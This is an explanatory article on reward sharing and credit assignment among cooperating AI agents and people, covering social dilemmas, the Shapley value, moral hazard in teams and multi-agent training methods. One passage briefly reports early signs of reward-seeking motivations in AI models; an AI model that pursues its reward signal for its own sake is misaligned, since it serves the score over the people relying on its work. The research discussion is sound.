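# Reward sharing and credit assignment among cooperating AI agents and humans

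## What do reward sharing and credit assignment mean?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each member of a team, or each action, contributed to a joint result. Reward sharing is any rule by which part of one member's reward goes to other members or counts in their objectives. Both come up whenever AI systems work on a joint task with each other or with people. They are separate problems, and solving one can leave the other unsolved.

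A small programming team illustrates the difference between reward sharing and credit assignment. In *COSAC*, Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained four language models to write short Python programs in sequence: a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer. Each model sees what the earlier ones wrote. Only the finalizer's program is scored, by the fraction of unit tests (small automatic checks) it passes.

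Suppose the program passes eight tests out of ten, for a score of 0.8. Perhaps the plan was sound and the implementer made a mistake. Or perhaps the implementer's draft would have passed all ten, but the reviewer persuaded the finalizer to change a correct line. The score would be the same in both cases. Credit assignment means working out which one happened, which is a factual question about cause and effect even when nobody can answer it exactly.

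Suppose a customer pays $100 for the program, and the money has to be split among the four firms that run the four agents. An equal split requires no knowledge of who did what, and a split by cost is based on how much computing each firm used. A split by contribution requires credit assignment first. The best-known rule of this kind is the Shapley value, under which each member receives its average marginal contribution over all orders in which members could join the team. Even knowing for certain that the reviewer spoiled two tests does not determine whether its owner should get $25, $10 or nothing.

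Credit is hard to trace over time as well as between agents. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) calls these the temporal and structural problems. Chess is the usual example of the temporal problem. The player gets +1 for a win at the very end, but the last move alone rarely earned it. Language models face the same problem on long tasks. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a software engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments) per task. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) adds that in a team, credit must also be traced through roles, messages and the choices of the orchestrator, the model that decides whether to create another agent. If the orchestrator creates a tester that isn't needed, the tester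 is hardly to blame for the waste. There is little research on this so far. Of the 56 core methods in Zhang's survey, which runs to July 2026, four deal with several agents.

### Agents, returns and Markov games

In this field, an agent is a system that observes, acts and is scored on the results. It may be a small network trained from scratch or a language model with tools. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a probability for each possible action. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely.

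What the algorithm tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task), usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, an apple a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. A low γ makes an agent short-sighted, which matters in any task where the benefits of restraint come late.

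The Markov game is the standard model for several agents. At each step, every agent sees all or part of the state of a shared environment and picks an action. The game is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agents' combined actions. Those actions also determine a separate reward for each agent. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) sorts these games by how the agents' rewards relate. In fully competitive games, the rewards add up to a constant, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In fully cooperative games, every agent receives the same reward, called a team reward. All other games are mixed, and most problems with reward sharing arise in them.

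A team reward removes conflicts of interest between agents but makes it harder to tell whose actions earned the reward. Maisonhaute and colleagues give an example of each effect. Suppose two agents gather resources from a field, with a small penalty for every step that passes. If each is rewarded only for what it collects itself, one agent may do best by rushing to the resources nearest its partner, even though the job then takes longer. With a team reward, both gain by dividing the field between them. But suppose agent A sees a resource and walks away from it just as agent B collects another. Both receive +1, so A's learning algorithm makes walking away more likely. Individual rewards would avoid that mistake but bring back the competition for resources. Much of the work on training teams aims to avoid both problems.

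### Three things called reward

In the example above, one resource produced two rewards of +1. This is possible because a reward in training is only a number in a computer. A programmer can copy it to any number of agents, or add a bonus, without taking reward away from anyone.

Reward changes an agent's policy. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that trained agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily for itself. On that view, an agent trained on a team reward has acquired certain habits, not a desire for the team's points. The question is still open, since Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of motivations in AI models that resemble reward-seeking. Either way, the reward often stops when training ends, and the agent keeps acting without it.

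A payoff stated in a prompt differs from a reward used in training. For example, a researcher tells a language model, "If you both cooperate, you each earn 3 points", and asks for its choice. Usually no one receives any points and the model's weights don't change. The model responds to the description of a reward in whatever way its earlier training has made likely.

Money, computing time and food are rewards in a third sense. They are scarce, so a dollar for the planner is a dollar that the reviewer does not get. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) build their theory around this constraint in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, where agents commit to hand over part of what they earn and the total stays the same. They object to methods that give agents extra internal rewards for good behaviour, because these often leave unexplained where the additional reward comes from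 and may not be rational for an independent, self-interested agent to adopt. This objection matters to four firms with $100 between them, but much less to someone who trains all the agents.

Real stakes also change how people take part. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), a review of experiments on cooperation, describes a study with groups of eight. Each person made a single choice, and keeping the money paid $8 more than cooperating, whatever the others did. Some participants became tearful, and some wanted to leave by the back door to avoid those who had betrayed them. Experimenters who paid in points or trivial sums reported no such reactions. Dawes thought there were too few studies to know whether high stakes also change the experiments' conclusions.

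A finding about one kind of reward is at best a hint about the others. For example, a training method that gives every agent the same score doesn't show how to divide a computing budget among them. A language model that shares generously in a described game may do so because generous answers are common in its training data, so its generosity there is weak evidence of what it would do with a real account it could empty.

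### A dilemma in four cells

Sharing becomes difficult when what is best for each agent is bad for all of them. A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if all do so. The simplest case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Willis and colleagues build their version from two rules. An agent that defects (acts selfishly) gains 1 for itself. An agent that cooperates gives 3 to the other. Agent A's payoff comes first in each cell:

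| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns A 1 more whatever B does, so game theorists call it a dominant choice. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Whenever one of them switches to defection, that one gains 1 and the other loses 3, so the joint total drops from 6 to 4 to 2. The cells with 4 and 0 most clearly show free-riding, which means taking a share of a joint benefit without contributing to it.

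Dawes states the same structure for any number of players. D(m) is what a defector gets when m players cooperate, and C(m) is what a cooperator gets. In a dilemma, D(m) > C(m + 1), so a player always gets more by defecting, and D(0) < C(N), so all N players get more if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. In one experimental game from the review, each of five players either keeps $8 or has the experimenter give $3 to each of the other four. Each player gets $12 if all give and $8 if all keep, but any single player always gets $8 more by keeping.

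Payoffs determine which choice is dominant, but people do not always make that choice. In the study with groups of eight, 31% cooperated when they could not talk to one another and 72% when they could. Dawes explains this by distinguishing payoffs from utilities. People also care about others' earnings, norms and their own conscience, so the game as they experience it may not be a dilemma. Much of the work on cooperative agents deliberately creates the same effect by changing what the agent's objective includes.

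The payoff table also shows why the kind of reward matters. If both agents receive the joint total, as with a team reward, the cells become 6, 6 for mutual cooperation, 4, 4 when one defects and 2, 2 when both do. Each agent now gets 2 more by cooperating, whatever the other does, so the dilemma disappears. Training rewards can be duplicated freely, but if the rewards were dollars, someone outside would have to double the total. The agents could instead pool their earnings and split them equally, which gives 3, 3, then 2, 2, then 1, 1. Cooperation is still dominant, and no extra money is needed. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) treats a team reward as this second arrangement, in which each of n agents keeps 1/n of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others.

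### Cleanup and Harvest

Cooperation is difficult in practice mostly because agents must first discover which actions are cooperative, and because the benefits may arrive long after the sacrifices. A single choice between two buttons leaves out both difficulties, so researchers use small video games on a grid. Two of these games, Cleanup and Harvest, appear throughout the literature.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes a game called Cleanup, in which five agents collect apples from a field for a reward of 1 each. Waste builds up in a river some distance away, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow. Above a certain level of waste none grow, and each episode starts just above that level. Some agent has to leave the field to clean the river, which earns no reward in itself, while those who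 stay collect the apples that the cleaning makes possible.

In Harvest, agents need to limit how many apples they pick, rather than do work as in Cleanup. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game. Apples are again worth 1, but they regrow only near other apples. In the version that Hughes and colleagues used, an empty spot has a 5% chance of regrowing at each step if at least three apples remain within two squares, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and no chance with none. Reducing the nearby apples from three to one therefore raises the average wait for regrowth from 20 steps to 200, and a patch picked bare stays bare until the episode ends. The agent that strips a patch gets the apples at once, but everybody loses the regrowth. This is hoarding in the sense that matters for shared resources,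 which is keeping or using up more than one's own task needs in a way that harms others.

Hughes and colleagues checked that the games are dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate and others to defect. In Cleanup, they made defectors by removing the ability to clean, and in Harvest, they made cooperators by preventing them from picking in sparse areas. They then compared rewards for each number of cooperators and found a temptation to defect in both games. These dilemmas are looser than the one in the payoff table, since the formal definitions for Markov games require only that defecting bring more reward in some circumstances. Details also vary between studies, so two results "in Harvest" may come from rather different games. Hughes and colleagues let agents fine each other, which took 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. Perolat and colleagues had a beam that removed its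 target from play for 25 steps. The 2025 experiments by Willis and colleagues used seven agents and differently arranged apple patches.

Three measures are usual. Collective return adds up the rewards of all the agents, sometimes divided by the length of the episode. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is agent i's total reward and N the number of agents. It equals 1 when all earn the same and falls to 1/N when one agent takes everything. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. Over 1,000 steps a steady harvest scores about 500, and an early rush followed by famine scores far less.

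None of these measures is enough alone. In the payoff table, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both have an equality of 1, although mutual cooperation produces three times as much. Return and sustainability can also rise while conflict worsens, as Perolat and colleagues found when they trained twelve self-interested agents in Harvest. At first the agents moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes they had become so good at picking that they stripped the map of apples, and at the low point they collected less than half of what they had gathered when moving at random. Return and sustainability later recovered to slightly above their original levels because agents had learned to knock rivals out of play, which left fewer agents picking at any moment. A fourth measure, peace, counted the agents still in play, and it fell steadily while the other two rose.

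### Where the evidence comes from

Experiments like that one train agents from scratch. The researcher sets the reward, controls who meets whom and can repeat the run with new random seeds. But the agents need a lot of training in a narrow environment. Willis and colleagues used 18 million steps for each stage of training in their 2025 study. What such agents learn may work only with the partners and the map they trained with.

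Other researchers test language models without training them further. They describe a game in a prompt, or give the model tools and a task with a shared budget, and record what it does. This is quick and tests systems that people actually use, but the prompt's wording can strongly affect the results, and the Prisoner's Dilemma may appear many times in a model's training data. Deshmukh and colleagues took an intermediate approach with their programming team, starting with ready-made language models and training them further on a team reward.

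Experiments with people involve real money and real resentment. Some now include an AI system as a partner or as the one that divides the proceeds. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), a trained agent decided how much each human player received from a common pool, and the researchers judged it by the group's surplus and the Gini coefficient. They also ran the agent with simulated players, so the study could compare the simulation's predictions with people's behaviour.

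## How should a team's earnings be divided in theory?

Two branches of economic theory address how to divide what a team earns. Cooperative game theory starts from what every possible subgroup could earn and works out which divisions of the total are fair or stable. Contract theory starts from the members' choice of how hard to work, which depends on how they will be paid, so the rule for dividing the earnings also affects the total. The two can recommend very different payments for the same team.

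A cooperative game consists of a list of players and a number for each possible group of them, called the group's worth, which is what its members could earn without anyone else. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, notes that this description leaves out the players' moves and their timing, and assumes that outsiders cannot stop a group from earning its worth.

Suppose a planner, a coder and a tester, each run by a different firm, can take on software work in any combination. The coder earns $40 alone. The planner and tester earn nothing without the coder, since neither writes code. The planner and coder together earn $70, the coder and tester $60, and all three $100.

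The Shapley value averages what each member adds over the six orders in which this team could form. If the planner joins first, it adds nothing. If the coder joins next, it raises the team's worth from 0 to 70, and the tester then adds the last 30.

| Order of joining | Planner adds | Coder adds | Tester adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, coder, tester | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Planner, tester, coder | 0 | 100 | 0 |
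| Coder, planner, tester | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Coder, tester, planner | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Tester, planner, coder | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Tester, coder, planner | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| **Average** | **18.3** | **68.3** | **13.3** |

For a team N of n members, with v(S) as the worth of group S, the same rule is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include member i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The formula requires the worth of every group, which is 7 numbers for three members, 1,023 for ten and over a million for twenty. Methods that use the Shapley value in training therefore approximate it.

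### The axioms behind the Shapley value

Averaging over orders may look arbitrary. The usual defence is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, which d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, set out as follows:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to what the whole team earns.
- Symmetry: two members who add the same amount to every group get the same pay.
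- Null player: a member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the team does two separate jobs, each member's pay for the pair equals the sum of its pay for each.

The proof is short enough to work through using the coding team as an example. It relies on the standard fact that any game splits in exactly one way into simple pieces, each of which yields a fixed sum if all the members of one particular group are present and nothing otherwise. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also builds on this fact. The coding team's $100 splits into $40 that needs only the coder, $30 that needs the planner and coder, $20 that needs the coder and tester, and $10 that needs all three.

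Within each piece, the necessary members are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares. Everyone else is a null player and gets nothing. By additivity, each member's total is the sum of their shares across the pieces. The coder gets 40 + 15 + 10 + 3.3, the planner 15 + 3.3 and the tester 10 + 3.3. These totals equal the averages in the table.

So anyone who dislikes the result has to reject an axiom. Critics most often reject the null player condition, because a decent team might pay something to a member who turned out to add nothing. The egalitarian Shapley values pay such a member by mixing the Shapley value with an equal split. With half the weight on each, the coder gets $50.8, the planner $25.8 and the tester $23.3. Whether people divide money in any of these ways is an empirical question.

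### Divisions that no subgroup would leave

Some members may leave a team if they would earn more on their own, even when the division of earnings satisfies attractive axioms. The core is the set of divisions under which no subgroup could earn more by itself than its members receive in total.

The Shapley division of the coding team's earnings is in the core. The coder gets $68.3 and could earn only $40 alone. The planner and coder together get $86.7 and could earn only $70 as a pair, while the coder and tester get $81.7 and could earn only $60. An equal split is not in the core, because it gives the coder $33.3, less than the coder could earn alone, and gives the planner and coder $66.7, less than the $70 they could earn as a pair.

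But the core allows many divisions, including one in which the coder takes all $100, because the planner and tester can earn nothing without the coder. Serrano treats the core as a prediction about what free bargaining might produce and the Shapley value as a recommendation, which seems the right way to read them.

The Shapley value lies in the core here because each member adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one inside it. For example, the planner adds 30 by joining the coder alone and 40 by joining the coder and tester. Game theorists call such games convex. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, proved that in a convex game the value is the centre of gravity of the core's corner points, so it always lies in the core.

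Outside convex games there is no such guarantee. Suppose the full team earned only $72, with every other number unchanged. Under the Shapley value, the coder would then get $59, the planner $9 and the tester $4. The planner and coder would get $68 together, less than the $70 they could earn without the tester. The tester gets more than the $2 it adds to that pair because its average includes an order in which it joins the coder alone and adds $20.

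Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, calculated how often the Shapley value is in the core for three players. They considered games in which merging groups never loses value and the core is not empty, and treated all values of the two-player groups as equally likely. The Shapley value was in the core in 64% of these games, though only 30% of them were convex. In other games the core is empty, as in Serrano's example of a majority vote in which any two of three players can take the whole prize. Whatever the division, some pair can do better by excluding the third.

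### Why sharing the output weakens effort

All of this assumes the $100 is fixed. In practice, members choose how much work to do, and often nobody else can see how much they did. Economists call this problem moral hazard. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1981; final version 1982) showed that no rule that simply divides what a team produces among its members can solve it.

The following version comes from *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004). Each of n members chooses an effort aᵢ, which costs that member vᵢ(aᵢ). The team produces x, which rises with each member's effort. Only x is visible, so member i's pay, sᵢ(x), can depend only on x. The payments always add up to x.

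A member's effort is efficient when the last unit of it adds as much output as it costs, so ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′. A self-interested member stops where the last unit raises its own pay by as much as it costs, so sᵢ′ × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′. The two conditions match only if sᵢ′ = 1, meaning each member receives all of every extra dollar the team earns. But the payments add up to x, so the members' shares of an extra dollar add up to one dollar, and two or more members cannot each receive all of it.

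Border calls this a "fake proof", since it covers only smooth payment rules, and a rule with sudden jumps might do better. The full argument covers those rules too. Suppose output falls slightly short, by ε. Any of the n members might have caused the shortfall, so to deter them all, the rule must cut each member's pay by at least what that member would have saved by slacking. At the efficient level of effort, each would have saved about ε, so total pay must fall by about nε. But a rule that always pays out exactly the output, x, can cut total pay by only ε.

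Equal sharing can lose more than half of a team's surplus. For example, four members produce output equal to the sum of their efforts, and effort a costs a member a²/2. One more unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs a at the margin, so the efficient effort is 1. Output is then 4, total cost is 2, and the surplus is 2. Under equal shares, each member chooses a to maximise a/4 − a²/2 plus a quarter of the others' output. The best choice is 0.25 whatever the others do. Output drops to 1, total cost to 0.125, and the surplus to 0.875.

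This is a social dilemma. Each member nets 0.5 when all four work fully and about 0.22 when all hold back, but a member who holds back while the others work fully nets 0.78. Larger teams fall further short of the efficient surplus, which is n/2 for n members. Equal shares produce only 1 − 1/(2n), so a hundred members would achieve 0.995 out of a possible 50. Unequal percentages would lower the surplus further in this example.

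### Outsiders and better measurement

Holmström's remedy was to stop paying out exactly what the team produces. In Border's version, each member receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. Suppose the four members each get 0.9 when output is at least 4. If the other three put in full effort, the fourth nets 0.4 by doing the same and at most zero by doing less.

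Someone outside the team has to keep the rest of the money, or the members would be tempted to share it among themselves after narrowly missing their target. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, calls this outsider a "budget breaker" and treats the need for one as a reason why firms have outside owners.

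The bonus scheme is fragile, though. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium if everyone expects the others to do nothing. The outsider keeps 0.4 when the team succeeds but 3.9 when it stops at 3.9, so the outsider gains from a small failure and should not be able to cause one. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that a harsh group penalty also will not work when luck can lead the same effort to different outcomes.

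*Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (2024) describes a less abrupt arrangement, in which each member receives the full value of any output it adds and the firm recovers the surplus through fixed transfers. In the example, the firm would pay each member an amount equal to the whole output and charge each a fixed fee of 3.5. Every member then works fully and just breaks even, and the firm keeps the surplus of 2. Full effort is now best for each member whatever the others do. But the members must be able to pay the fee when output is low, and the firm again gains if output falls.

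Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that Holmström's remedy does not generally work when members dislike risk. He also found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a poor result, can sometimes produce efficient effort without money leaving the team. The strict impossibility result therefore depends on members caring only about their average payoff. Even when they do, budget-balanced schemes often come close to efficiency, according to later work by Legros and co-authors cited in the Academy's account. In these schemes, members depart slightly from the efficient plan in ways that make cheating easier to trace.

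The simplest solution is to observe what each member did. If each of the four receives the output it added, each chooses an effort of 1, and the payments still add up to the total. The impossibility proof no longer applies, because the cause of any shortfall is known. Comparing members can also help show what each one did, because it filters out luck that affects them all. Holmström writes in his abstract that "competition per se is worthless", so the comparison is useful only for the information it provides.

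### Why a trainer can pay everyone in full

Someone who trains agents can ignore the budget, because copying a training reward is free. With a team reward, each of the four agents gets the whole of every extra unit the team produces, as Holmström's condition requires. Full effort is therefore best for each agent, but the credit assignment problem remains.

A trainer can also record each agent's costs, such as tokens or time steps, and divide them among the team. If every agent's reward is a quarter of the team's surplus (output minus everyone's costs), each agent gains most when the surplus is largest, so full effort is again best. This is why an equal split removed the temptation to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whose payoffs already included what each side gave up by cooperating. In Holmström's problem, the agents share the output, but each bears its own cost of effort.

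The limit applies again to money and computing time, since nobody can copy them. Each firm also pays its own computing bill, which the others may not be able to check. A firm that quietly switches its reviewer to a cheaper model keeps all the savings but, under equal shares, bears only a quarter of the damage.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether language models respond to this kind of incentive. In one experiment, an agent could answer its own question for 0.35 points, or give up k points to find out which option was unsafe for its partner. Helping made the team succeed, which earned 1 point, and the agent's share of that point varied. The agent gained by helping only if its share exceeded the 0.35 + k points it gave up. If k is 0.20, the agent needs a share of more than 0.55, so an equal split between two agents is too little, even though helping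 earns the team 1 point and the agent gives up only 0.55.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched to helping at very close to the predicted share, with an average error of 0.013 across nine costs. The average errors for Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 were 0.024 and 0.030. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping lowered its own payoff, and Opus in 46.3%, though both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly. The payoffs existed only in a prompt, and how readily Fable helped depended on the set-up. In the full game, without scripted partners, Fable sought the information in 55.6% of episodes when it was free and in 5.6% when it cost 0.15.

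### Choosing and paying a team

Holmström's theory explains what good incentives require, but a buyer of work also has to decide whom to hire. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) surveys recent research on this decision. A principal (the person or firm that pays) offers each agent a fraction of the reward if a project succeeds. Each agent either works, at a cost, or doesn't. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded. When the agents in a set S work, f(S) is the probability of success, and therefore the expected reward.

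To make agent i in team S work, the principal has to offer at least

αᵢ = cᵢ / [ f(S) − f(S without i) ]

where cᵢ is the agent's cost. The less an agent adds to the team, the larger the fraction it needs, since slacking then barely affects its chance of being paid. The Shapley value goes the other way and pays less to members who add less.

In Feldman's example, a project earns 1 if it succeeds, and working on it costs each of two agents 0.25. The chance of success is 50% if one agent works and 75% if both do. To hire one, the principal offers half the reward and makes an expected profit of 0.25. If both work, each adds only 0.25 to the chance of success, so each needs the entire reward to cover its cost. The principal would then pay out twice what the project earns and lose 0.75 on average, so it hires only one agent.

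With many candidates, there are too many possible teams to check one by one. Even when each agent adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, finding the best contract is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. A fast algorithm can, however, get as close to the best profit as the principal likes. When each agent adds less as the team grows, Paul Dütting and co-authors proved in *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022) that a fast algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the best profit. The algorithm gives each candidate a price based on their cost and picks the group that adds the most value after subtracting the prices. The guaranteed fraction is small, 1/128 in Feldman's sketch of the main step. A 2025 result by Dütting and co-authors shows that some gap from the best profit is unavoidable unless the algorithm makes an exponential number of queries about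 possible teams.

The principal's problem is harder still when agents complement one another, as in the coding team. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best profit in such cases. Complementary skills make it hard to choose whom to pay when effort is hidden, even though they make it easy to find a stable division of a known total.

Better measurement also helps here. *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (Castiglioni, 2023) studies principals who can see a separate outcome for each agent and pay accordingly. For one class of problems with diminishing returns, a fast algorithm gets the principal about 63% of the reward under the best contract, minus a small error. Anyone paying for a team of AI agents therefore has good reason to spend some money on logs and separate tests for each agent before designing a clever bonus.

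### When members join and leave

The Shapley value handles some changes of membership well. If the tester leaves, the coder and planner earn $70 together, and the planner's pay falls by $3.3, from $18.3 to $15. If the planner leaves instead, the tester's pay also falls by $3.3, from $13.3 to $10. These losses are equal for every pair, so neither member can threaten the other with a bigger loss than it would face if the other left. Adding a fourth agent that contributes nothing changes nobody's Shapley payment, whereas an equal split would give that agent $25. This difference matters when an owner can create extra agents almost for free.

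It is less clear what should happen when a member leaves with its pay and the others divide the rest. Serrano describes a consistency axiom, satisfied by the core, under which the remaining members' payments should still be acceptable. Suppose the tester takes $13.3, leaving $86.7, and the coder could still hire the tester back at that price. The coder could then keep $60 − $13.3 = $46.7 without the planner. Recalculating the Shapley value gives the coder $66.7 and the planner $20, instead of the original $68.3 and $18.3. If the coder could rehire the tester for $10, the tester's Shapley value in a team with only the coder, the recalculation would give the original figures. A team that expects departures should therefore agree on rehiring terms in advance.

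Wang and colleagues study teams in which the designer controls only some of the agents. They split a team's value into internal cooperation, which depends only on the controlled agents, and external teamwork, which involves at least one uncontrolled agent. If the designer controls the coder and tester but not the planner, $60 of the $100 is internal and $40 is external. Training the coder and tester only with each other would not account for the external $40.

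The method uses the Shapley axioms as constraints on what each agent learns about its own value. Without the efficiency axiom, the result is the Banzhaf index, which averages a member's contribution over all the groups it could join, giving each group equal weight. For the coding team, the index gives $67.5, $17.5 and $12.5, which add up to $97.5. In the three-player majority vote, it gives each player half the prize, or one and a half prizes in total. It therefore can't be used to divide money, but training rewards need not add up, and the relaxed version worked better on some benchmark tasks. Both versions improved performance with unfamiliar teammates. Teams in this framework form at the start of each episode, so it has no rule for paying an agent that leaves halfway through a job.

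## How can a team's result be traced to each agent?

When all agents learn from one team reward, each agent's learning algorithm must isolate the effect of that agent's actions on a score that mostly reflects its teammates' actions. If eight agents each add an independent and equally variable amount to the score, seven-eighths of the variation in each agent's reward comes from the other seven.

This noise averages out over enough runs, so an agent's better actions will still be followed by slightly higher scores. But the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the team, and a single run by a team of language models can use a lot of computing time.

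### Lazy agents

A second problem may persist even with extra runs. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a two-player soccer team whose reward is the number of goals. If one player happens to become the better scorer first, the team does worse on average whenever the weaker player shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves. Such a player is usually called a lazy agent. In the paper's experiments, the problem appeared when a single network controlled both agents. One agent learned a useful routine, and the other stayed idle because its exploration interfered with the first.

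"Lazy" here describes the outcome of training, not a motive. In Holmström's problem, a team member who slacks avoids the burden of effort, but effort is no burden to a lazy soccer player.

Teams of language models can end up the same way. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) found lazy agents in such teams and traced them to the loss function of multi-turn GRPO, a popular training method that samples several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its remedy combines a Shapley-inspired measure of causal influence with a program-checkable reward for restarting. Rewarding agents partly for their own results can also keep them active, but the trainer then has to know what those results are.

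### Difference rewards

The classic way to find out is the difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer proposed in 1999. It is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without agent i:

Dᵢ = G(whole team) − G(team without i)

The subtraction removes whatever the others would have achieved anyway, along with much of the noise. It also keeps the agent's interests in line with the team's. Agent i cannot affect the second term, so it can raise Dᵢ by one point only by raising the team's score by one point.

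The coding team from the previous section earns $100 with all three members, $60 without the planner, nothing without the coder and $70 without the tester. The difference rewards are therefore $40 for the planner, $100 for the coder and $30 for the tester. They add up to $170, more than the team earns, because they count joint work more than once. For example, $30 of the team's earnings depends on both the planner and the coder, and each gets credit for the full $30.

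This is not a problem in training, but three firms cannot split $100 this way. They could scale their difference rewards down to $23.5, $58.8 and $17.6, but each firm's payment would then depend on the others' difference rewards, and a firm could gain by making its partners look less necessary.

Difference rewards can also be too small. If two testers would each have caught the same bug, removing either one changes nothing and both get zero, although the team needed one of them. A similar problem arises when a task needs several agents at once. If a box takes three robots to lift, a robot that arrives alone gets no credit for being in the right place. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes a 2016 method, D++, that handles such cases by adding imagined copies of the agent and checking whether the score would rise.

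The second term is the main practical difficulty because it describes something that never happened. Tumer and Agogino obtained it in 2007 by running their air traffic simulator once more for each agent. Many environments have no simulator that researchers can rewind, so most of the deep learning methods that followed tried to learn the term from experience.

### COMA, VDN and QMIX

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA (2018), trains a critic, which is a network that predicts the team's return for each action an agent might take. The agent's credit is the prediction for the action it took, minus the average prediction over all its possible actions, weighted by how likely it was to choose each one:

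Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) Q(s, a with i's action replaced by b)

Suppose the critic predicts a score of 0.8 if a code reviewer changes a certain line and 1.0 if it leaves the line alone, and the reviewer was equally likely to do either. The average prediction is 0.9, so changing the line gets a credit of −0.1 and leaving it alone gets +0.1, however well or badly the rest of the team did. This requires no reruns, but the credits are only as accurate as the critic's predictions.

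Value decomposition takes a different approach, splitting the prediction itself into one part per agent. The value-decomposition network (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues assumes that the team's value is roughly a sum:

Q_team ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Value-decomposition networks (VDN) estimate the team's value as a sum of parts, one for each agent. Each part depends only on what that agent has observed and done. The learning algorithm compares the sum with the team reward and uses the error to update every agent's network, so the agents never need individual rewards. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own part, which also maximises the sum. In two-player maze tasks, VDN clearly outperformed both a central controller and agents that each learned alone from the team reward. Sharing one network between the agents also helped to prevent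 lazy agents.

QMIX (2018) loosens the sum into any mixture that never falls when one agent's part rises:

Q_team = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ), with ∂Q_team/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The agents can still choose separately, and the mixture covers more situations than a sum. If a job gives a reward of 1 when both agents work and 0 otherwise, no sum can match all four outcomes, but a monotone mixture can. Neither method can represent a job that gives a reward of 1 when two programmers choose the same language and 0 when they choose different ones. Python is then the right choice only if the partner also chooses it, so no single ranking of one agent's choices is always right. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) states that VDN, QMIX and a third method, QTRAN, are based on the assumption that each agent's best action by its own values must also be part of the best joint action.

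That assumption is hard to defend for language models. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a message can help or harm depending on its context. For example, a detailed plan may help a weak coder but distract a strong one.

Shapley-based training avoids the double counting in difference rewards, but it needs scores for groups that would never work together, such as a tester and a planner with no coder. Trainers use approximations instead, some of them very rough.

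These methods now serve mostly as baselines. MAPPO (2022) is a common default. It gives every agent the team reward and uses a central critic only to predict how well the team will do from a given situation. For language models, researchers have largely gone back to the original idea of rerunning the task, since text is easy to restart from an earlier point.

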